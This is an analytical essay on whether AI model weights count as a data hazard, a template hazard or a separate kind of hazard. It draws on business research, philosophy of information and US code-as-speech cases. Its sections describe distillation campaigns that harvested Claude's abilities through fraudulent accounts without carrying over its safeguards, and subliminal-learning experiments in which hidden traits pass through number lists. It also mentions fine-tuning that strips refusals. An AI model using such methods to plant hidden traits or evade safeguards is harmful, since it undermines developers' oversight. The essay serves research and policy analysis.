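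The assumption is much weaker for general language models. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gained its ability to write exploits from general improvements rather than specific training. The relevant training data presumably included much ordinary software, which no reasonable system would classify as hazardous. Data levels can't identify a dangerous model in advance if the danger comes from combining harmless data.

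### Why an ability is not an item of data

The usual ways of handling a data hazard depend on people being able to identify the data. Many DNA synthesis companies compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences. This works for the 1918 virus because its genome is known, and an order that contains a large part of that genome will resemble it. Similarly, a censor can put a secret blueprint on a list, search files for it and remove any copies.

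A list of what a model can do would have to include outputs that don't exist yet. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that nobody had reported. The model worked it out from the program. The training data contained no description of the flaw, so an inspector who knew every document in it would not have found the flaw there.

Checking a model for a hazardous ability is also harder than checking it for memorized text. To find out whether a model has memorized *Harry Potter*, researchers compare its output with the book. There is no equivalent text for the ability to find software flaws, so they have to test the model on tasks. The result depends on the prompts, the agent software and the number of attempts, and someone else may later get better results from the same weights. Failing to extract a document likewise doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorized it, but the tester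 at least knows what text to look for.

No one can identify an ability by comparing weight files. Rounding a model's weights changes most of the numbers but usually has little effect on its abilities. Two companies can also independently train models that have the same ability but completely different weights. A regulator who banned one particular file would miss both the rounded copies and the independently trained models. Viral genomes vary too, but scientists can often recognize a close relative by counting the letters that differ, whereas counting the weights that differ between two models reveals very little about whether they can do the same things.

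The last difficulty is removal. GenBank's operators could delete the 1918 influenza genome without affecting any other entry, although they couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. A developer can't simply find and delete the weights that let a model write exploits, because that ability relies on the same knowledge of programming that lets the model repair software. Even a model trained without any published exploits might be able to write new ones.

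## Weights as template hazards

For an ability that nobody can locate in a weight file, a list of dangerous documents is little help, and the concept of a template hazard may be more useful, because people can copy a working example without knowing which of its features make it work. Business researchers have studied this kind of copying for decades, and many of their findings also apply to weights.

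### Copying a practice that nobody fully understands

Bostrom introduces templates through "implicit forms of information", such as the processes and organizational structures that give one firm an advantage over another. His footnote cites the strategy scholar Michael Porter and the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) argued that much of a firm's knowledge lies in its routines, or regular ways of doing things, and that no single employee has to understand a whole routine.

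A firm that opens a second factory can use the first as a template. When something goes wrong there, the staff can check how the first factory handles it. Nelson and Winter called this replication and distinguished it from imitation, where a rival sees the products but can't inspect the factory and has to fill the gaps with its own ideas.

In *Replication as Strategy* (2001), Winter and Szulanski applied this to companies that grow by opening many similar outlets. They contrast the template with the "Arrow core", named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. The Arrow core is full knowledge of which features are worth copying, how to produce them and where they will work. A firm with this knowledge could copy only what matters. Firms rarely have it, so it can be safer to copy the whole working example, including parts that may turn out to be irrelevant.

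Gabriel Szulanski calls this lack of knowledge causal ambiguity. In a profile by the business school INSEAD (2020), he explains that people without the knowledge can't predict results because they don't know which factors are at play. According to the profile, he showed that people learn more from watching a good practice in action than from any instruction book.

The most detailed evidence comes from Rank Xerox, the copier company's European subsidiary. *Template Use and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (Jensen and Szulanski, 2007) followed three successive attempts to spread practices across 15 western European countries over eight years. Template use varied between attempts, which created a natural experiment, and practices spread more easily when the countries had a working example to copy. However, this was one company, and nobody assigned the templates at random, so other changes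 between the attempts may explain part of the difference.

In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Winter, Szulanski and colleagues used a large set of franchise data to test managers' common belief that a new outlet should adapt to local conditions, and they linked inaccurate copying to failure. Gupta, Hoopes and Knott argue in *Redesigning routines for replication* that a firm may still have to redesign a routine before introducing it in a completely new setting, although the redesign they studied failed.

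### How far weights resemble a routine

Weights are an extreme case of causal ambiguity. Nobody could copy only the numbers that let a model write exploits, but copying the entire file always reproduces that ability.

A file is also much easier to replicate than a routine. A new branch has to train its own staff, who will do some things differently, and the branch it is copying may be in another country. Anyone who downloads a weight file has the template itself and can go back to it at any time.

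Adapting copied weights is less risky than adapting a copied business. A franchise owner who changes a practice may unknowingly remove something essential. Editing weights by hand would carry the same risk, but fine-tuning software calculates the changes. People can therefore adapt a model without knowing why it works, though they may damage abilities they don't test.

The difference between a paper and a weight file also has a parallel in business. *Principles or templates?* (Oldroyd, Morris and Dotson, 2019) analyzed 237 international consulting projects. Projects that drew on general principles tended to respond better to what the customer wanted, while those that drew on templates were more cost-effective. Similarly, a paper gives readers principles they can apply to a new problem if they understand them, and a weight file gives its holders a finished result at little cost.

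### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

In the simplest form, the developer sends the teacher many requests and saves the answers. The student then trains on these answers just as it would on text written by people. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the training program reduces

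*L* = −Σ log *p*_S(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁),

where *p*_S is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the request and the earlier tokens. *L* falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Engineers call this hard-label distillation, because the student sees only the token that the teacher picked.

Soft-label distillation uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible token. At each position, the program can reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

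*D* = Σ *p*_T(*v*) log [*p*_T(*v*) / *p*_S(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, to which the teacher gave probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. *D* would be about 0.18, and it would reach zero when the two sets of numbers matched. The student learns which token is best, and also how good the alternatives are.

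Soft labels, the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, contain far more information than the text it generates. The models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) had a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, so the teacher supplied 50,304 probabilities at each position instead of one token. Someone with the teacher's weights can calculate all of these probabilities, but a customer of an online service may receive only the text.

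In Nelson and Winter's terms, copying a weight file is replication, and distilling a rival's closed model is imitation. The developer doing the distilling can see the model's outputs but cannot inspect its weights.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of using distillation to "free-ride" on its models and those of other leading laboratories, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, mainly to obtain its abilities in coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly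 half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The numbers soon grew. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below assume that each campaign ran throughout the period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
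| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

If each of Alibaba's exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 151 billion tokens. That is almost half of what the K2 Team used for supervised fine-tuning of its largest model, so a campaign of this size could supply much of the fine-tuning data for a leading model.

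However, an exchange is not necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. The counts also come from a company that competes with those it accuses and supports restricting their access to chips. But OpenAI reported a similar case in September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. CyberScoop also reported that three US security agencies called distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy for developing AI. The Chinese embassy dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

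It is less clear how much ability the copies gained. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation produces similar models to sell at a lower price but doesn't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Nelson and Winter would expect this of a rival who can't inspect the original.

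Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation could help a student model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves a model's performance on nearly every task. Anthropic gives no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the result fits the pattern of templates, where someone who copies an example may get features they never singled out.

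The company also found that Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the student. This is unsurprising, because some safeguards, such as programs that screen requests and ban accounts, run outside the model. A developer who collects only useful answers also gives the student few examples of refusals.

Distillation can transfer abilities from a closed model to one with public weights. Anthropic warned in February that the risk would multiply if companies released distilled models openly. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models. How much of any Kimi model's ability comes from Claude is unknown.

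### Traits passed on through numbers

In distillation, a person can usually read the teacher's answers and see roughly what the student will learn, but not always. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a student could pick up a teacher's preference for an animal from lists of numbers that never mentioned animals, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original design:

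1. The researchers instruct the teacher to love a particular animal and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid examples remain.
3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, is fine-tuned on these examples.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

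The share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9 percent before training to as much as 50.4 percent when the researchers used the model's default system prompt. The training numbers looked meaningless to people, and a filter for words about wolves would have removed none of them.

The effect was fragile. The 50.4 percent came from testing the student with the same background instruction used in training, which identified it as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. Without any background instruction, the share was 12.9 percent. It was 19.9 percent when only the test instruction identified the student as ChatGPT, and 97.9 percent when both the training and test instructions did. The researchers found no effect for dolphins or in the Llama 3.1 model they tried.

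The effect also depended on how much of the model the training could change. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains only a small set of adjustments. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adjustments and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they produced the effect while training all the weights of Pythia-160M, which has only about 160 million. Both results may be right for the models tested.

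*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student model could become more likely to express related traits as well as the teacher's own trait. A developer who tested the student only for the teacher's known preference could miss the related traits.

### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect did not occur when teacher and student came from independently trained models. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when the two start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument uses the squared difference between the two models' outputs as the error.

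Let *w*₀ be the shared starting weights and *d* the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For a given request, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

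*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This holds whatever the request is about, even numbers. If the student starts from different weights, the difference between the outputs also reflects everything else that separates the two models, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This argument applies to small steps and doesn't determine how strongly the trait will show. It also doesn't rule out transfer between different models, which Tang and colleagues later found. They used families of Pythia models in which the initial random weights and the order of the training data varied. A run counted as a success if the student ended up more likely to name the animal than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

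| What teacher and student had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| The same initial weights, but a different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The same data order, but different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither initial weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even between Pythia and OLMo, two differently designed models, 14 percent of runs beat every control, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one. The percentages depend on the many training settings the researchers tried, so they don't show how often the effect would occur in practice.

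Tang and colleagues also looked for the signal by counting how often the teacher used each number and making new lists of numbers drawn at random with the same frequencies. These lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. Part of the trait was therefore in the frequencies, which a statistician could have measured but would have had no reason to connect with an animal.

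In the soft-label experiments, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each token. The teacher's preference still passed to the student. It shrank sharply when the researchers removed 43 animal names from the calculation, but it didn't disappear in the tests where both models had the same origin.

Subliminal learning is the closest match to Bostrom's idea of copying without awareness, because the person running the training doesn't know what the student model is learning. But the experiments mostly shifted preferences in small models, often by a few percentage points. They don't show that a model could learn to write an exploit or plan a virology experiment from lists of numbers. Learning those skills would presumably require much larger changes to the weights.

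Open-weight models make the strong form of the effect more likely, since thousands of people can fine-tune copies of the same model. If one of them trains a version with an unwanted trait and publishes data it generated, others may fine-tune the same original model on that data. Outsiders who distill a closed model have to start from a different model, and Tang and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models.

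### Whether running a file counts as copying an example

The main objection to calling weights a template is that someone who runs them is using a tool rather than following an example. A Rank Xerox branch that has copied a practice can continue it after the original branch closes, and a person who copies a role model keeps the habit when the role model is gone. But someone who runs a weight file learns nothing from it and loses the ability if they delete the file.

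The usual reply is that distillation and fine-tuning are imitation by machine. This works well for distillation, because after training the student model can do the task without the teacher, as the new branch can without the old one, even though no person has learned anything. Bostrom's own example of competing firms supports the idea that an imitator doesn't have to be a single person who has the skill, since on Nelson and Winter's account a firm can reproduce a routine that none of its employees fully understands.

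The reply works less well for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples from another model is a form of distillation. Otherwise, the program modifies the downloaded weights to imitate examples in the new data. For instance, a person who fine-tunes a model on their own laboratory records is not treating the model as an example to follow.

The reply also doesn't cover people who only run a model, such as the Anthropic engineers who asked for an exploit and had one the next morning. They got the exploit by running the original model, and no person or machine acquired the model's skill from the request.

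### Releases that the label fits

A closed model can also be a template hazard, because offering a capable model as a service exposes its behavior to imitation. Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges with models whose weights Anthropic has never published. Developers can make this imitation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent.

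The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, and the weights make a better template because anyone who has them can calculate the soft labels and generate unlimited answers. But people who have the weights can just copy them, so they need distillation only when they want the ability in a different model, such as one that fits on a cheaper computer or combines the abilities of several teachers. The template hazard label therefore best fits the release of a capable model that is too large for most people to run, when they could run a smaller student.

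Published training records fit Bostrom's original example even more closely. At each stage of training, another laboratory can compare its own run with the K2 Team's checkpoints and logs, much as staff in a new factory can check their work against the old one. It can also copy settings without knowing why they work. Because engineers do the copying here, the hazard still depends partly on their skill and on whether their employer can afford the computing power.

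The label "template hazard" fits poorly when the finished file already does what an attacker wants. A custom model that produces abuse images of a particular child and an exploit from a toolkit are both dangerous because people can run them. A programmer might learn from the exploit or train another model on the images, but preventing all such imitation would leave most of the harm in place.

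## Weights as a separate kind of hazard

Most people who have a weight file run it, and the terms "data hazard" and "template hazard" both leave out that use. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that a trained model is both information and a tool. It is information because people can inspect, copy and share its files, and a tool because, on a suitable computer, it can write the conclusion of an essay or sort social media posts into political categories. If this is right, a classification based only on information will miss part of the risk of releasing weights.

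### Using a model without having the file

A developer can let people use a model without giving them its weights. Shevlane compares this to giving someone a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building. Customers of an online service get this kind of access when they send requests to the model. A developer can also share only the model's outputs. DeepMind at first gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about protein structures associated with COVID-19, but kept the model itself.

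Researchers have trained models that work well only for someone who enters a secret key, so a person could have the weights file and still be unable to use the model properly.

Shevlane thinks the distinction matters because withholding some information works for facts but works badly for tools. A government can announce how many nuclear warheads it has and keep other facts about them secret. But practical know-how has many uses, some good and some bad, and no level of disclosure allows only the good ones. People either know too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it however they like.

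DialoGPT, a chatbot built by Microsoft researchers, often gave offensive answers. The researchers published the model but left out the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could run the whole chatbot.

This argument applies equally to weapon blueprints, which Shevlane mentions alongside software, as do his points that a developer can't take a file back or stop recipients from passing it on. Weights differ from blueprints in how people can use them without having a copy. Someone could order a single finished weapon from a person who has the blueprint, while a customer of an AI service can make a new and different request every minute.

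Shevlane also draws a comparison with laboratories that make DNA to order and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The model corresponds to the DNA synthesizer here, whereas people who call weights a data hazard compare them to the genome. The synthesizer is the better match for a general model, since both turn a customer's request into a product and the owner of either can refuse. But a weight file, unlike a synthesizer, is a general-purpose machine that people can copy as easily as a document, and none of Bostrom's six modes describes that combination.

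### Colburn on text and machinery

Shevlane takes the idea of a dual nature from the philosophy of software, particularly Colburn's *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (1999). Colburn begins with a dispute over encryption in which the US State Department barred an author from exporting a book on cryptography because it came with a floppy disk of encryption programs. The author could have freely exported the book without the disk, even though the same programs were printed in it. People who wanted to distribute the programs called them text, while those who wanted to restrict them called them a mechanism.

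Davis, Samuelson and colleagues had tried to combine the two views in 1996 by describing software as "a machine whose medium of construction happens to be text". Colburn thinks this is a mistake. He separates the medium in which programmers describe a program from the medium in which a computer executes it, and shows how one leads to the other:

1. A programmer writes *c = a + b*, which refers to numbers and doesn't mention any particular machine.
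2. A compiler translates this into three simpler instructions: copy *a* into a register (a small store inside the processor), add *b* to it, and copy the result to *c*.
3. An assembler turns each instruction into a string of 32 zeros and ones.
4. A loading program puts the computer's memory into physical states that stand for those zeros and ones. Early programmers did this by hand, flipping switches on the front of the machine.

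Steps 1 to 3 produce descriptions, and only the physical states in step 4 make anything happen. According to Colburn, text by itself never causes a computer to do anything. The execution matches the description because engineers spent years designing processors and translation programs to make it match. He compares the description and the execution to two clocks set to tick in perfect time.

Colburn therefore supports the new category less than Shevlane's citation suggests. He accepts that a program has an abstract description and a physical realization, but not that a single object is both text and machine. His account also makes the State Department's distinction between the book and the disk look like a matter of convenience, because a reader of the book could type in the programs and run them, and the disk mainly saved the typing.

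Weights fit Colburn's account less well than ordinary programs do. A programmer describes what a program should do, and other programs translate that description into a form a computer can execute. Nobody writes a description of how a model repairs software or composes a poem. The training program sets the weights directly, and engineers' code specifies only the arithmetic to perform with them. For most of a model's abilities, people have the version a computer executes but no readable description from which it was translated.

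### Factual and instructional information

Another philosopher, Luciano Floridi, offers a way to classify the information in a weight file. His *Philosophical Conceptions of Information* (2009) gives a widely used definition of information as data that follow the rules of some system or code and have a meaning. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Semantic Conceptions of Information*, distinguishes between factual and instructional information.

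Factual information describes a situation, while instructional information is meant to help bring one about. A red light flashing on a car's dashboard can be both, since it indicates that the battery is flat and that the driver needs to recharge or replace it. The entry's examples of instructional information include recipes, orders, chess moves, musical scores and the digital files of a program.

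Weights clearly meet the first two conditions, since they are numbers arranged in the order that the architecture requires. It is less clear whether they have a meaning. Floridi holds that data can have a meaning that nobody understands, and gives the example of Egyptian hieroglyphs before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. Weights differ from hieroglyphs, though, because they have no author who meant something by them.

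Tree rings are a closer parallel to weights. They carry information about a tree's age because the number of rings depends on the number of years, although nobody put that information there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this environmental information, and says that a sunflower or a photocell can make practical use of such information without processing any meaning. In much the same way, an inference program uses the weights' dependence on the training text without interpreting it.

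Weights resemble tree rings in how they originate, but people run them like a program file to produce something. Use matters more than origin when classifying a hazard, so "instructional" is the better label, even though the file contains no steps for anyone to follow.

### A weight file is neither true nor false

Bostrom's definition of information hazards is hard to apply to weights because it covers only true information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, instructions and software "cannot be true or false". The advice to use only batteries of the same voltage is not true or false, and neither is a weight file of 379 billion numbers. On a strict reading, then, a weight file can't be an information hazard.

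But a strict reading would exclude several of Bostrom's own examples. A blueprint for a hydrogen bomb is a set of instructions, and a bad role model isn't a statement of any kind.

A blueprint can be restated as a factual claim, such as "a device built to this plan would explode", and a genome as the claim that a certain virus has a certain sequence. Weights can also be restated this way, as the claim that this architecture with these weights gives output *y* for request *x*. But a claim of that form is true of every model, including one that produces gibberish, so its truth doesn't distinguish a dangerous file from a useless one.

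Bostrom limited his definition to true information to set aside the harms of being misled, many of which he considered obvious. People who download weights aren't misled by them, so his reason doesn't apply to weights. For instructions, the nearest equivalent to truth is whether they work. A plan for a bomb that doesn't explode fails in roughly the way a false statement does. A definition that covered information that is true or that works would include blueprints, exploits and weights but still exclude ordinary falsehoods.

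Even with this amendment, weights fit awkwardly, because one file can produce both true and false outputs. The models in the laboratory trial gave novices correct procedures as well as the wrong DNA fragments. Some of the most harmful outputs are false, such as a fake sexual image of a real child. Bostrom chose not to discuss harm from false information, so his paper, once amended, would cover the file but not the image it made.

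Philosophers also disagree about whether information has to be true. Fred Dretske wrote that false information is no more a kind of information than decoy ducks are a kind of duck. Others, including Colburn in a later book, count meaningful data as information whether they are true, false or neither. But this dispute is mainly about factual information, and people on either side can accept that a program file is instructional information.

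### Whether infrastructure misuse already covers weights

Weights may not need a new category, because Bostrom already defines an information infrastructure misuse hazard, in which a system working as specified serves a harmful purpose. A model that writes an exploit on request seems to be an example.

The term fits a model that a company runs as a service, because the company, as operator, decides how people may use it, as with Bostrom's government database. It fits released weights less well, because everyone who downloads them becomes an operator.

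"Working as specified" is also hard to apply to a model. The designers of a database decide which records people can search, but nobody specified that Claude Mythos Preview should be able to write browser exploits. If someone fine-tunes a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, it works as they intended but no longer as its developer specified.

Even if the term "infrastructure misuse hazard" covers weights, it doesn't replace the proposed category. Bostrom's table lists infrastructure misuse among the effects of information, separately from the six modes of transfer. The term describes how a weight file leads to harm, but not how the file can pass an ability from a developer to a stranger when neither of them could describe the ability.

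### Older files with a dual nature

Weights are far from the first thing that people could either read or run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports that most writers think a program can be both an abstract thing and a sequence of physical operations. A DNA synthesizer can process a genome, and a 3D printer can turn a design file into a solid part for someone who knows nothing about engineering. If this dual nature were enough to justify a new category of hazard, that category should have existed decades ago.

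The usual reply is that weights are more general than a genome, a printable design or an exploit. In *y* = *f*(*x*; *w*), a general model gives a different output for each request *x*. A genome or a printable design has almost no *x*, because the only possible request is to make the thing it describes. An exploit takes slightly more input, such as the address of a target, but it always attacks the same flaw.

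The weights of a capable language model combine generality with ease of use far more than any earlier kind of file did. Generality alone doesn't set them apart, since a compiler can translate any program, including an exploit. But the compiler's user needs the skill to write that program. An exploit from a toolkit takes hardly any skill to use, but it does only one job. A capable model is nearly as general as the compiler and can be almost as easy to use as the toolkit.

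Weights are also unusually easy to adapt. A person has to understand a design to change its blueprint safely. A genome with different letters is easy to order, but the effects of the altered virus are hard to predict. A programmer has to understand both the old flaw and the new one to adapt an exploit. A fine-tuning program computes the changes to a model's weights from examples, so the user doesn't have to understand them. Shevlane therefore calls AI dual-use on two levels: people can misuse a system directly, and they can modify a system that was safe as its developer built it.

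Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons (the small units that make up a network) before and after fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in the first stage of training, which may be why so little further training is needed.

These are differences of degree, and they don't apply to every weight file. A custom model that only produces images of one person is about as narrow as an exploit. Language models are also making other files easier to adapt, for example by filling gaps in published exploit code. A category that contains both programs and weights is therefore easier to justify than one that contains weights alone, and "capability artifact" is a suitable name. Within that category, general models deserve separate treatment because of their range of uses.

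### Whether weights will stay unreadable

The case for a separate category also seems to depend on nobody being able to read weights, which may be changing. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, long believed that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

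In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also argues that neurons often grow from one concept into related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

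Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

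Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron seemed to mix unrelated concepts because it was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it added "John" to the output in both cases. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

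*Media Monitor*, however, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings are understood. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found that adding a single set of numbers to a model's internal state could steer it toward four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was added, and that someone who had seen the effect at one strength would not have guessed the others.

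Understanding single neurons also differs from understanding a whole calculation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested this on 23 open models by removing as many neurons as possible for each token while keeping the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to stay fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron description per second, a person would need more than three days to read those for a single token in the largest model.

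AI agents could do that reading much faster, so the number of neurons may not be a lasting obstacle. It is less clear who will do the work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models and now concentrates on research that could help safety within about 18 months. The change reflects urgent needs and doesn't show that the original aim is impossible.

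If weights become readable, developers will be able to treat them more like a data hazard. An inspector might find a stored fact in the file before release. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons already help auditors find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Readable weights could also become a hazard in the older sense, because a person might learn a dangerous technique by studying them.

Even if people could read model weights, there would still be a reason to put them in a separate category, because people can use the file without reading it. Script kiddies already do this with exploit code, which programmers can read. A full description of a model also wouldn't list everything it can produce, since the output depends partly on what people give it, such as the OpenBSD code in which Mythos Preview found an old flaw.

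### Four files compared

The table assumes a general language model. A narrow model would be closer to the exploit program on most rows.

| Property | Weapon blueprint | Pathogen genome | Exploit program | Weight file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for comprehension | High, because builders must understand the plan | Low for making the DNA, high for making a working virus | Low if the program is finished, higher if it is incomplete | Low for getting an answer, but using it may take expertise |
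| Fixed content | Yes, one design | Yes, one organism | Mostly, one flaw or a few | The numbers are fixed, but the output depends on the request |
| Range of uses | Narrow | Narrow as a weapon, wider in research | Narrow, and it shrinks as people install patches | Very wide |
| Ease of alteration | Hard without engineering knowledge | Easy to change the letters, hard to predict the effect | Moderate for a programmer | Easy with fine-tuning software and suitable examples |
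| Use without possession | Only by ordering the finished object | Only by ordering the DNA or virus | Possible if someone else runs the attack | Routine, through an online service |

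## How courts and export rules have classified code and weights

US courts have been deciding since the 1990s whether files that people can both read and run count as speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, so a program that counts as speech is harder to ban. Judges first decide whether the First Amendment covers a file and, if it does, whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. They have upheld restrictions on programs that they accepted as speech.

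### The same code in a book and on a disk

The encryption dispute in Colburn's opening example reached court as *Karn v. State Department*. Philip Karn, who had not written the book, wanted to export the code and asked the State Department about the book and the disk separately.

In February 1994, Phil Karn asked the U.S. Department of State whether he needed permission to export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that includes the source code for several encryption programs. The department replied that its controls didn't apply to the book. A week later, Karn asked about a disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article, on the same list as tanks, body armor and military radar. It explained that people could turn the text files on the disk into a working program "with little effort".

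Karn argued that the disk was speech because people could read the code on a screen. The disk also included comments, which explain a program to other programmers and which a computer ignores. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment applied, but still ruled against him.

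Richey used a test from a 1968 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule may restrict expression as a side effect only if the government has the power to make the rule, the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it restricts no more expression than necessary. The State Department wanted to keep foreigners under US surveillance from encrypting their messages, and did not object to what readers might learn from the code.

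Karn also pointed out that people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe would call this an argument from counterfactual possession. Richey considered it a foreign policy question for the president and declined to examine it.

The judge found it reasonable to treat the book and the disk differently because Karn conceded that the printed code took more time and effort to use. A typist could copy the printed code without understanding encryption, so the distinction depended on the labor involved. The government revised its encryption rules while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the lower court in 1997.

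### Source code as a language for programmers

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the source code or the paper describing it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in his favor. According to Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, the judges thought that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

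The ruling relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely and to check one another's work, as the Third Circuit noted when it reviewed the older cases in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Ninth Circuit gave no opinion on object code, the zeros and ones that a computer runs, because nobody had shown that people used it to express anything. A dissenting judge regarded source code as a tool for building encryption software, even if academics sometimes share it to show what they have built.

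The opinion has no legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then let Bernstein post his work, and the rehearing never happened. People still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech". Rozenshtein thinks it supports a much weaker claim, that something can be speech even though it is code.

Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. A program's function would matter only when judges weighed the government's reasons for restricting it, which the Sixth Circuit left to the lower court.

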